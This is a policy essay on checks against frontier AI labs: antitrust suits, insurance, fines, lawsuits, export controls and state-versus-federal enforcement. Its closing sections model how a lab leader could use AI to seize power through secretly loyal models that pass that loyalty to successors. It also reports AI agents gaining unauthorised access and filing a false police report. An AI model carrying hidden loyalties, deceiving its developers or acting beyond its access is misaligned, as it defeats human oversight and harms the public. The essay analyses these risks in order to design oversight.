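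In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September, four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want a court order ending the alleged agreement and damages of three times their losses. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs cite no leaked documents and do not call the safety concerns fake. They rely on press reports and the executives' statements, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk.

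These are allegations, and statements in favour of slowing down do not by themselves prove an agreement. Still, if the suit turns executives' public remarks into evidence against them, they may prefer to discuss safety in private, where evaluators and journalists would learn less about what they had agreed.

Earlier cases support the suspicion behind the suit. In the 1970s a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that this was no defence, because the law assumes that competition serves the public. In another case, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote at its annual meeting against approving plastic conduit. The association rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that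 the manufacturers could be liable under antitrust law. A Standards Authority that decided which models counted as dangerous would give its founders a similar opportunity to limit competition in the name of safety.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse" but accepts that safety talks can go ahead under a suitable structure. The three labs behind the Authority are among the market leaders. A joint slowdown would save them the cost of racing each other, and would protect their lead if it also bound their challengers.

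The case for coordination is that competition produces the danger. Engineers who bid against each other on price could still refuse to design an unsafe bridge, and a client or building inspector could reject one. But a lab that pauses because its model seems dangerous may only let a company that does not pause take the lead. Customers cannot correct this by choosing safer products, because much of the harm would fall on people who bought nothing. If the danger is as great as the labs' own staff believe, a year of slightly worse chatbots would be a small loss to consumers by comparison.

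Looking at what a particular agreement restricts is more useful than trying to prove either side insincere, because executives can fear their own technology and also welcome a rule that weakens their competitors. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both kept the right to release any model, and customers learned more about both. An agreement to delay new models restricts output directly and needs a much stronger justification.

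Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) similarly opposed a formal exemption but thought government guidance would help. A company can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed agreement, and the department answers in a "business review letter". One contributor thought a standards organisation could work within existing law. Another doubted that today's antitrust agencies would do the job well. A favourable letter would not stop consumers from suing, as the four in *Buist* did.

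Congress could protect the labs from such suits by statute, and a bill from Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Adam Schiff (D-California) addresses the issue. Several of the Chamber's specialists distrusted this approach. One warned that technical change could make a statutory exemption obsolete, and said guidance would be easier to amend or withdraw.

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it, and other labs pause work on similar models, until someone has analysed the danger and put precautions in place. They described four versions, in which labs pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire a common auditor, or are legally required to pause. A common auditor would test every member's models and warn the others when one failed, so rivals would not have to exchange secrets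 directly. An auditor with its own criteria would also be harder to mistake for a cartel than a group of executives deciding when to release their products.

The common auditor would know more about frontier AI than any single lab. It would have to protect that knowledge from thieves and its own staff, and a mistake in its tests would affect every member at once. Its power to make the labs pause would come from a contract, so a lab that thought it was about to win the race might break the contract and pay the damages.

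## Who can penalise a frontier lab

A lab that broke its contract with a common auditor would owe damages to the other members. Bodies outside the industry can also penalise a lab, and most can do so without its consent. The table lists penalties from mild to severe.

| Penalty | Who can impose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bad publicity | Journalists, researchers, employees who speak out | It costs a lab little unless other people act on it |
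| Lost customers | Businesses, consumers, government departments | Much of the harm may fall on people who are not customers |
| Higher premiums or refused cover | Insurers | A lab can often go without insurance |
| Fines | The European Commission; American courts, at a state attorney general's request | American fines are tiny beside a lab's revenue |
| Lawsuits | Anyone with a valid legal claim | They can take years |
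| Ban on release | The US Commerce Department, the European Commission | The lab may still use the model itself |

### Publicity and lost customers

In response to press reports, OpenAI stopped pressing departing staff to agree never to criticise it, but it gave up little by doing so. A report that a lab had hidden a dangerous test result would do the lab little harm unless customers, employees or officials acted on it.

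Customers can penalise a lab for having too many safeguards as well as for having too few. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in February that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War (the Pentagon) then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Fortune (2026) reported that the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers by mid-June.

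### How insurance restrains a company

An insurer pays for its customers' accidents, so it gains when they have fewer. It can inspect a company before insuring it, base the premium on what it finds, require precautions, and exclude harms it does not want to cover. Nuclear insurers already use INPO's standards in this way.

Suppose an AI company wants $100 million of cover against damage that its agents do to other people's computers. After an inspection, the insurer estimates the chance of a full claim at 2 percent a year. The expected loss is $2 million, and the insurer adds 50 percent for expenses and profit, so the premium is $3 million. Restricting what the agents can access would cost the company $1 million a year and halve the risk. The premium would fall to $1.5 million, leaving the company $500,000 a year better off. The insurer can also write the restriction into the policy and refuse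 to pay if the company drops it.

Insurance works well when claims are small and independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $10 million claim. It can expect about ten claims a year, totalling $100 million. If each business pays $150,000 a year, the premiums cover 15 claims, and a $100 million reserve covers another ten. A year with more than 25 claims would almost never happen.

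Now suppose that all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and that each year there is a 1 percent chance that a flaw in it makes them all claim at once. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer must have $10 billion available in case they all claim. If investors want a return of 8 percent a year on the money they put at risk, each business must pay about $833,000 instead of $150,000, and many would rather go uninsured.

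A catastrophe could be far larger than that. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital between them, so they could not pay for $10 trillion of damage. There are also no records of past AI catastrophes from which to work out a premium. The expected annual loss from a $10 trillion catastrophe is $10 billion if the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, but only $100 million if it is 1 in 100,000. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus, which Nolan quotes, that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

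Insurers cap what they will pay, which weakens their incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. Suppose a lab has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. A precaution that halves the risk would save the insurer an average of $500,000 a year and everyone else nearly $5 billion. The insurer would therefore spend no more than $500,000 a year to find out whether the lab had taken the precaution.

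A compulsory liability pool like the one for American reactor owners might help. If a law made every frontier lab pay after a catastrophe at any of them, the labs would have a financial reason to demand the right to inspect each other.

### The insurance market for AI

Many insurers have begun by excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader clause for policies that protect directors and professionals, which excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI.

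Other companies sell insurance designed for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla began selling policies at Lloyd's of London for losses from malfunctioning chatbots. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass.

These insurance products mostly serve businesses that build on or use AI. The labs have had more difficulty getting cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses that directors' insurance is costing more and that insurance did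 not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic kept operating after paying much of that settlement itself, so insurers could not stop a rich lab just by refusing cover.

### Whether insurers make anyone safer

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do much of a safety regulator's work, and sometimes do it better. An insurer sees claims from many companies, so it learns which precautions prevent accidents. Unlike a government inspector, it also loses money if it misjudges a risk. Ben-Shahar and Logue accepted that insurance can make people careless, but thought premiums and policy conditions could more than make up for this.

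Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have little reason to reduce risk. An insurer can profit from a dangerous customer by charging enough. If it pays for safety research, competitors can copy the results. A customer who dislikes strict conditions can switch to a less demanding insurer.

Some kinds of insurers monitor their customers much more than others. From the 1860s, when boiler explosions were common, the Hartford Steam Boiler company sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, cyber insurers began to require basic defences such as two-step login. But Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who interviewed participants in the directors' insurance market, reported in *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) that insurers did almost nothing to monitor directors after selling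 them a policy.

Boiler inspectors knew how to recognise a weak boiler, and the insurer that employed them paid when they missed one. Insurers of AI agents may reach a similar position as claims accumulate. Directors' insurance is a closer comparison for abuses by a lab's leaders, and the evidence from it supports Abraham and Schwarcz's view that insurers often do little to reduce the risks they cover.

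### Deliberate misuse

Insurers generally do not pay for harm that a customer causes on purpose. Under California's insurance code, they are not liable for an insured person's wilful acts, and directors' policies usually exclude fraud and crime once a court has established them. If a lab's leaders secretly trained a model to obey them above everyone else, the insurer would probably owe them nothing for the consequences, so it would have no financial reason to check for such training.

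Some precautions against accidents and theft would also hinder a dishonest executive. Banks buy insurance against theft by their own staff, and insurers commonly expect two people to approve large payments. A lab's insurer could similarly require that nobody, including the chief executive, can act alone to copy a model's weights or change its training. It could also require an outside firm to record who did what. These conditions would reduce claims for stolen weights and careless mistakes, so the insurer would have its own reason to enforce them.

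A law could go further by making insurers pay the victims of deliberate misuse. British motor insurers must compensate people whom a driver injures on purpose, and can then try to recover the money from the driver. A similar law for labs would give an insurer a financial reason to monitor the conduct of a lab's leaders. The insurer might leave the market instead, but if insurance were also compulsory, the lab could not legally operate without finding another insurer. A government would still have to be willing to enforce the law against the lab.

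### What the laws fine

Three laws aimed at the developers of advanced models provide for fines.

| Law | In force | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| European Union's AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

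Late amendments reduced the maximum fine in California's SB 53 from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's legislature had passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut them as part of a deal with the governor. New York's fine is still higher for repeat violations, consistent with Elinor Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions.

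SB 53's fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that threshold. For a lab with annual revenue of $50 billion, it is 0.002 percent of revenue, while the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. Suppose such a lab skips a test it promised to run and earns an extra $10 million a day by releasing a model early. If the authorities have an even chance of finding out, the expected fine equals 72 minutes of the extra revenue in California and 75 days of it in Europe.

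A single action by a lab can violate SB 53 in several ways, so the fines may add up, and a finding against the lab would also bring bad publicity. But the law leaves safety standards to the companies. It requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that expects to be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write vague ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the power to check them, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

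SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" leaves out some serious events. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, causes harm on a catastrophic scale, or involves the model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The break-in at Hugging Face might therefore not have required a report.

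The law also barely covers a lab whose leaders use an obedient model to gain power. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. A model that carries out its owners' plan under their close supervision may fit none of these categories. The law also exempts lawful activity by the federal government. Ordinary criminal law would still apply to leaders who hacked a government or bribed an official, but a prosecutor would first have to learn of the crime.

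The European Commission can fine a lab for breaking the safety rules or for refusing to provide information or access to a model, and the fines are large enough to matter to any lab. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change them. But the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, so a lab could argue that it does not cover models kept for internal use. The Commission may also hesitate to fine American companies, because President Trump has threatened tariffs in response to earlier European penalties on technology firms. If that threat deters the Commission, the US government has influence over a check that looks independent of it.

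### Lawsuits

A private claim can cost a lab far more than an American fine. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries was 1,500 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Anyone with a valid claim can sue without a regulator's permission, so courts can act even if officials choose not to.

Having to pay compensation is a weak deterrent when the harm exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $10 billion a year, but the lab's owners can lose no more than the company, so their expected loss is $1 billion a year. If they care only about money, they won't take any precaution that costs them more than $1 billion a year.

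A report from the legal research institute LawAI recommends three changes for certain kinds of AI harm. Some developers would be liable even without proof that they had been careless, and some would have to buy insurance. Courts would also award larger punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to deal with uninsurable catastrophes.

In the example, the missing incentive is $9 billion a year. Suppose the lab has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a small accident that could easily have become the catastrophe. If a court awarded $90 billion in punitive damages after each such accident, the lab's expected costs would rise by the missing $9 billion a year. The lab would pay before the catastrophe, while it still existed. But the US Supreme Court has said punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, an award of $90 billion would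 be 9,000 times the compensation.

Some plaintiffs have asked a court to prevent the harm instead. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Their suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the suit asks a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

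The complaint opens with the Hugging Face break-in and lists later incidents, including one in which an AI agent gained access to an Australian government health database and another in which an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at about 25 percent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) says the plaintiffs name five unlawful practices, among them building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. By 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

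The plaintiffs' case would be hard to win. Under the statute, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, and most of the harm these plaintiffs fear has not happened. A judge may also doubt that a general law on business practices lets one state court halt an industry. Any order would bind only the companies in the case, so their competitors could carry on.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business are also defendants in *Buist*, whose plaintiffs accuse them of agreeing to slow down. In both cases the plaintiffs use executives' public warnings against the companies. The labs could still comply with the law if a court ordered all of them to pause, because it would be hard to call obeying the order a conspiracy.

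### Anthropic's two withdrawn models

The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that breaks the AI Act. No American law requires a licence to release a model. Under agreements that Google, Microsoft and xAI made in May 2026, the Commerce Department tests their models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) notes that officials were not blocking releases. Trump's June executive order also kept testing voluntary and said it did not create a licensing requirement.

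On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. A LawAI memorandum on existing legal powers explains that software can be a controlled item, and that showing such an item to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it. A lab with foreign customers and staff cannot easily operate under such a restriction. Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington to argue against the order, and the models returned on 1 July.

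The episode is strong evidence that a state can stop a lab from selling a model. The department acted within days against Anthropic, one of the richest companies in the industry, which complied. No insurer, customer or auditor has comparable power. The government also had a plausible safety reason, since Trump's advisers had worried that Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

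The same events give reason to fear the state. The June order came four months after the government began punishing Anthropic for refusing to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. While Anthropic's staff were arguing their case, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, celebrated throwing the company out of the Pentagon. Outsiders could not judge whether the order enforced a rule or was retaliation, because the government had published no safety standard that the two models had failed.

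Courts have given Anthropic only partial protection. In August a federal district court ruled that the government's measures in the Pentagon dispute were retaliatory and violated the company's right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute was still unresolved in late October, eight months after it began, while the models were off the market for only 19 days. A government can therefore do much of the damage it intends before the courts reach a final decision.

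In June the government only blocked Anthropic's models, but in the Pentagon dispute it tried to decide what the models would do. The power to block is less dangerous, but a president who holds both powers can threaten to block a lab's products to pressure the lab to accept uses it would otherwise refuse. The president could also leave alone a lab whose leaders were allies.

The administration has since made other demands without citing a settled procedure. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the false report to the Philadelphia police, the White House told AI companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, contrast this with the voluntary system Trump had endorsed weeks earlier. They also report that Sam Altman has suggested giving the government a 5 percent stake in OpenAI. With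 that stake, the government would lose money if it penalised the company.

### If Washington overrides the states

Penalties under state law are among the few in America that a president does not control. California's attorney general answers to the state's voters and can sue a lab that the White House favours. Federal officials have tried to prevent such suits. A proposal in a 2025 budget bill would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 is written to give way wherever federal law overrides it.

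If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, labs would face fewer penalties, and a larger share of the remaining penalties would depend on the president. A national law with fines but only federal enforcers might raise the cost of an ordinary breach. But it would also let an administration disable the main public check on the labs by capturing the enforcing agency, which is the kind of common-cause failure that party bosses once exploited.

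Those who want one national law have reasonable arguments. Fifty sets of rules could conflict, and small companies would struggle to follow them all. Few states have the classified intelligence or the specialists needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A strict state could also in effect regulate the whole country, although only a minority of the country's voters live there.

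A federal law can meet many of these objections and still keep several enforcers. It could set minimum standards, let states add to them, and allow state attorneys general to sue when the federal government does not. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, report that Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. OpenAI would let state laws lead to a national standard and leave national security and highly technical reviews to the federal government. Google has taken no explicit position.

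### Governments outside the United States

Most governments have no frontier lab to regulate, so they depend on the United States and China to restrain theirs. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify them, and bring states together when AI becomes dangerously capable.

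The call's first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission, but nobody from the United States or China. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) reports that more than 30 countries had joined by October. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, a Finnish minister said the summit, held in Barbados on 23 November, had heeded the call.

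The call mentions no penalties, though its signatories could impose some. They can keep a model out of their markets. The Netherlands can also refuse to export machines made by ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. This penalty would be slow, because it would hurt chipmakers before labs, and blunt, because it would hurt every lab at once. It would also invite retaliation. But the Dutch government wouldn't need US permission to use it, although the US also has some control over the machines because they contain American parts.

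Komaitis supports mandatory testing but doubts that a new global institution is the answer. He would build testing centres in many countries and connect them through common methods, much as several bodies with narrow tasks run the internet. Governments would then depend less on the labs for evidence. The network would not help a small country punish a lab that refused to admit its testers, unless countries with larger markets joined in.

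### The missing steps

The irrigators Elinor Ostrom studied could move from a warning to a fine and then to the loss of water. American authorities have little between a fine of a few million dollars and an order that takes a lab's best models off the market. They cannot suspend a lab's licence until it fixes a fault, as a regulator can with a power plant, because labs have no licence. An official who finds a moderately serious breach must choose between a penalty the lab will barely notice and a very heavy one improvised under a law written for something else.

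Penalties for what happens inside a lab are also scarce. A ban on release costs a company revenue, but its leaders may keep using the model themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the state cannot order them to stop that use based on these summaries.

California may add some of the missing steps. In September 2026 it adopted laws on independent AI audits. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office calls their standards the first in the nation. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, recommends that the state also set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training as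 well as before release. Under these recommendations, the state could limit the use of AI to design its successors and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to adopt them.

The companies disagree about whether any official should be able to block a model. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic wants a new agency with that power, and Microsoft proposed licences in 2023. Google prefers that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body supervised by the government. OpenAI wants a stronger federal testing centre but does not say whether the centre could halt a release, and Meta rejects review before release. Anthropic also suggests assigning assessors to labs at random, which would stop a lab from choosing a lenient one.

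If California gained the power to order a lab to shut down, a president could no longer protect a favoured lab merely by leaving it alone. But that power would not help a lab that the president had singled out unfairly. That lab would still need a court willing to suspend the federal order quickly, and a government willing to obey the court.

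## Whether many centres could stop a lab's leaders from seizing power

A court order helps a lab only while officials obey courts. The hardest case for polycentric governance is when someone tries to end that obedience by using AI to take control of a country. The leaders of frontier labs are among the people best placed to try. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called AI companies themselves the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

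### How a seizure might unfold

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could remove an old protection against tyranny. Even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse an order or warn others. AI systems that outperform the best human experts and can control robots could replace these people. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI roughly that powerful if progress continues for another year or two.

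Forethought argues that three conditions raise the risk. An AI workforce may openly put one leader's orders above the law. AI systems may be secretly loyal to someone other than the users they appear to serve. A few people may have sole access to the strongest models. These conditions reinforce each other. For example, a chief executive could replace engineers with AI systems that obey only him, then have those systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including models that an army later buys.

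The plotters might then command automated forces, hack into them, or quickly build their own. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when nobody else intervened, so the plotters would not need to control every weapon. They might also avoid violence and use superior strategic advice and propaganda to win elections and weaken the courts.

| Stage | Who might notice | Who could act |
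|---|---|---|
| Leaders keep the strongest models to themselves | Staff, directors, and auditors who can see records of use | Directors and staff; no outside body has a clear power to stop internal use |
| They build in a secret loyalty | Colleagues who review the code, auditors who can see the training data, rival labs | Directors, customers who refuse the model, governments that can block its release |
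| Government and the armed forces adopt the models | Procurement officials, legislators, competing suppliers | Legislatures through the budget, courts, officials who cancel contracts |
| The plotters use force or set aside the law | Almost everyone | Soldiers, police, officials and citizens, if the plotters still need their cooperation |

As the plan advances, more people can notice it but fewer can stop it. At the beginning, the lab's directors could remove the chief executive by a vote, but they might see only that he has privileged access to a model, which he could justify on grounds of security or productivity. By the end, everyone could see what was happening, but a vote would no longer be enough to stop him.

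Automation also reduces the number of people who might report a plot. Suppose each person who knows of a plot has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. A plot that needs 50 engineers has a 92 percent chance of being reported, while one that needs two has about a 10 percent chance.

Forethought therefore recommends keeping different human teams in charge of different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. Several people should review the code, and the lab should store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights, so weights that were later changed would no longer match it. It cannot reveal a loyalty that someone built into the model before the lab took the fingerprint. To detect such a loyalty, auditors need the training data, the code and suitable research tools.

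If the plotter is a head of state or a general instead, the lab becomes one of the checks. Forethought points out that a government cannot change the terms of a supplier's contract on its own. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons was a check of this kind, although the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers.

### Where the comparison with a fishery breaks down

The communities Elinor Ostrom studied governed resources their members shared, and frontier AI has no obvious equivalent. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies her principles to data, computing power, models, shared knowledge and energy. Of these, computing power is the most like fish in a shared fishery, because two people cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once. But frontier labs buy or rent their chips, and a lab that uses more than its rivals breaks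 no common rule. Garrido-Merchán also finds that graduated sanctions are among the least developed parts of existing AI commons, where groups can do little to free riders short of excluding them.

A better candidate is the time available to check one model before the next arrives. When one lab speeds up, its rivals feel pressure to follow, and evaluators everywhere have less time. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that labs publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They use "review debt" to mean the danger of training or releasing a new model while important questions about the last one remain open. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have an interest in the idea. Still, it describes the race between labs well, since a lab that hurries gains for itself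 but leaves less time to check every lab's models.

A seizure of power is harder to describe as overuse of a shared resource. A farmer who steals water still needs his neighbours to maintain the canal, but a leader who seizes a state also gains control of the canal, the guards and the court.

The conditions that helped Ostrom's farmers are mostly missing here. The farmers could see when a neighbour's gate was open, but a secret loyalty gives other centres nothing to see. The labs' voluntary commitments do little to help because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, labs judge themselves by their own standards. The farmers also had a new chance to cheat, and to catch each other, every few weeks. A coup may happen only once, so graduated sanctions can work only against smaller breaches that come before it, such as an executive switching off the logging of his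 own requests.

Labs have a stronger motive than farmers to monitor each other. Suppose a rival lab is worth $500 billion and would lose everything if a competitor's leader seized power. If the chance of an attempt is 1 in 1,000 a year, a check that would stop half of all attempts is worth $250 million a year to the rival. The rival would be willing to pay for such a check, but it has no right to carry one out.

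Rough equality matters too, because overseers need some ability to judge what they oversee. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses the example of central banks. Bankers know more about money than legislators do, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and eventually appoint a new one. If the bank explains its reasoning badly, the other two checks still work. Rost argues that all three checks fail together when the gap in ability becomes extreme, because legislators who cannot judge performance at all will not know what to ask or when to dismiss anyone.

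Rost considers a superintelligent AI with an official role in government and sets aside the possibility that several such systems could check one another. A lab leader with sole access to such a system would have much the same advantage over directors and regulators. Rival labs with comparable models could reduce that advantage by lending their models to the auditors.

### Can the others still outmatch the leader?

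The circle of watchers failed when one member, or a group acting together, became stronger than the rest. Suppose a single scale could measure everyone's ability to coerce or resist others, whether it comes from money, computing power, AI or armed force. The leader of a lab has 40 units, and four other centres, perhaps a rival lab, a regulator, a state government and an army, have 15 each. Together the four have 60 and can stop the leader. But if one of them joins the leader, that side has 55 units against 45, and if two stay neutral, the leader has 40 against 30.

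These numbers describe a possible future. Today the police could close any lab in an afternoon. The comparison becomes close only if AI does much of the work of police and armies, or if the leader has enough influence over their commanders.

Now suppose the leader's strength grows by 20 percent a month and everyone else's by 10 percent. If *S* is the combined strength of the others, *L* that of the leader, and *g* and *h* are their respective monthly growth rates, the leader overtakes them after

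*t* = ln(*S*/*L*) ÷ ln((1 + *h*)/(1 + *g*)) months.

With 60 units against 40, that takes 4.7 months. If one of the four centres cannot act, it takes only 1.4 months.

Forethought gives several reasons why one lab might pull ahead like this. Once AI can do AI research, the first lab to automate it could improve its models much faster than its rivals. It could then use its lead to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or even sabotage them. Labs also use models internally for months before releasing them, and if progress speeds up, a few months could mean a very large gap in capability.

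A centre can also lose its strength by depending on the leader's models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through APIs. Suppose the three have equal shares, about 29 percent each, and four centres each choose one supplier independently. The chance that at least one centre depends on any particular one of the three labs is then about 75 percent.

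If that lab's leader can switch off the centre's models, the centre can no longer help resist the leader. If the models secretly obey the leader, the centre's 15 units may change sides, though nobody at the centre has decided to defect. Buying from several companies helps only if those companies are independent. Forethought warns that if all of an army's suppliers design their equipment with the same lab's AI, that lab might be able to subvert everything they make.

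### Can they act in time?

The moment at which the leader overtakes the others is also their deadline. They can meet it if

time to detect + time to agree + time to act < *t*.

OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face breach gives some idea of how long detection can take. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. This took about two months even inside the lab, with nobody trying to hide the agents' activity from the engineers on a leader's behalf.

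Suppose the other centres need 60 days to detect a plot, 30 to agree on a response and 10 to carry it out, 100 days in all. Alternatively, they could keep continuous records of how the lab uses its models, detect a plot in 10 days, and let one centre stop the lab's work within a day while the rest decide what to do. The table compares the two approaches, using the growth rates above unless it lists a different one.

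| Situation | Leader overtakes after | Response in 100 days | Pause after 11 days |
|---|---:|---|---|
| All four centres act | 142 days | In time | In time |
| One depends on the lab's models and cannot act | 41 days | Too late | In time |
| All four act, but automated research raises the lab's growth to 40 percent a month | 51 days | Too late | In time |
| One has already joined the leader | Already ahead | Too late | Too late |

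A growing lead and shared dependence therefore make both tests harder to pass, because they weaken the other centres and bring the deadline forward. Faster procedures help in the second and third situations, but no procedure helps once the other centres are already weaker.

Detection also depends on chance. Suppose auditors check every 30 days, with an even chance of finding the plot each time, and the centres then need 40 days to agree and act. With a deadline of 142 days, three audits come early enough to help, and there is a one-in-eight chance that all three miss the plot. With a deadline of 51 days, even the first audit comes too late. The one-in-eight figure is optimistic, because if one audit misses a secret loyalty, the next may well miss it too.

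An emergency pause has to actually stop the lab, so outsiders might need the power to cut off its electricity or rented computers. Even then, the pause would do little against a leader who was gaining power through political deals. A rival could also abuse the procedure by raising false alarms. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short pause that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal. They also insist that a power to stop is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it.

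### The case for one strong regulator

The dispute over centralisation predates the labs' current power. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared international regimes in other fields. They thought a central body would have more political weight and reduce duplicated work. But it might also be slow and brittle, and strict rules might deter countries from joining. They warned that locking in a bad design could be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

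The best argument for a single regulator within one country is speed. It can give an order without first persuading other bodies, and a lab cannot play it off against a more lenient regulator. It can also gather scarce experts in one place. Air passengers rely on a regulator rather than competing airlines to ground unsafe aircraft, and Amodei takes aviation as his model for regulating AI. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse a release that failed to meet high safety standards.

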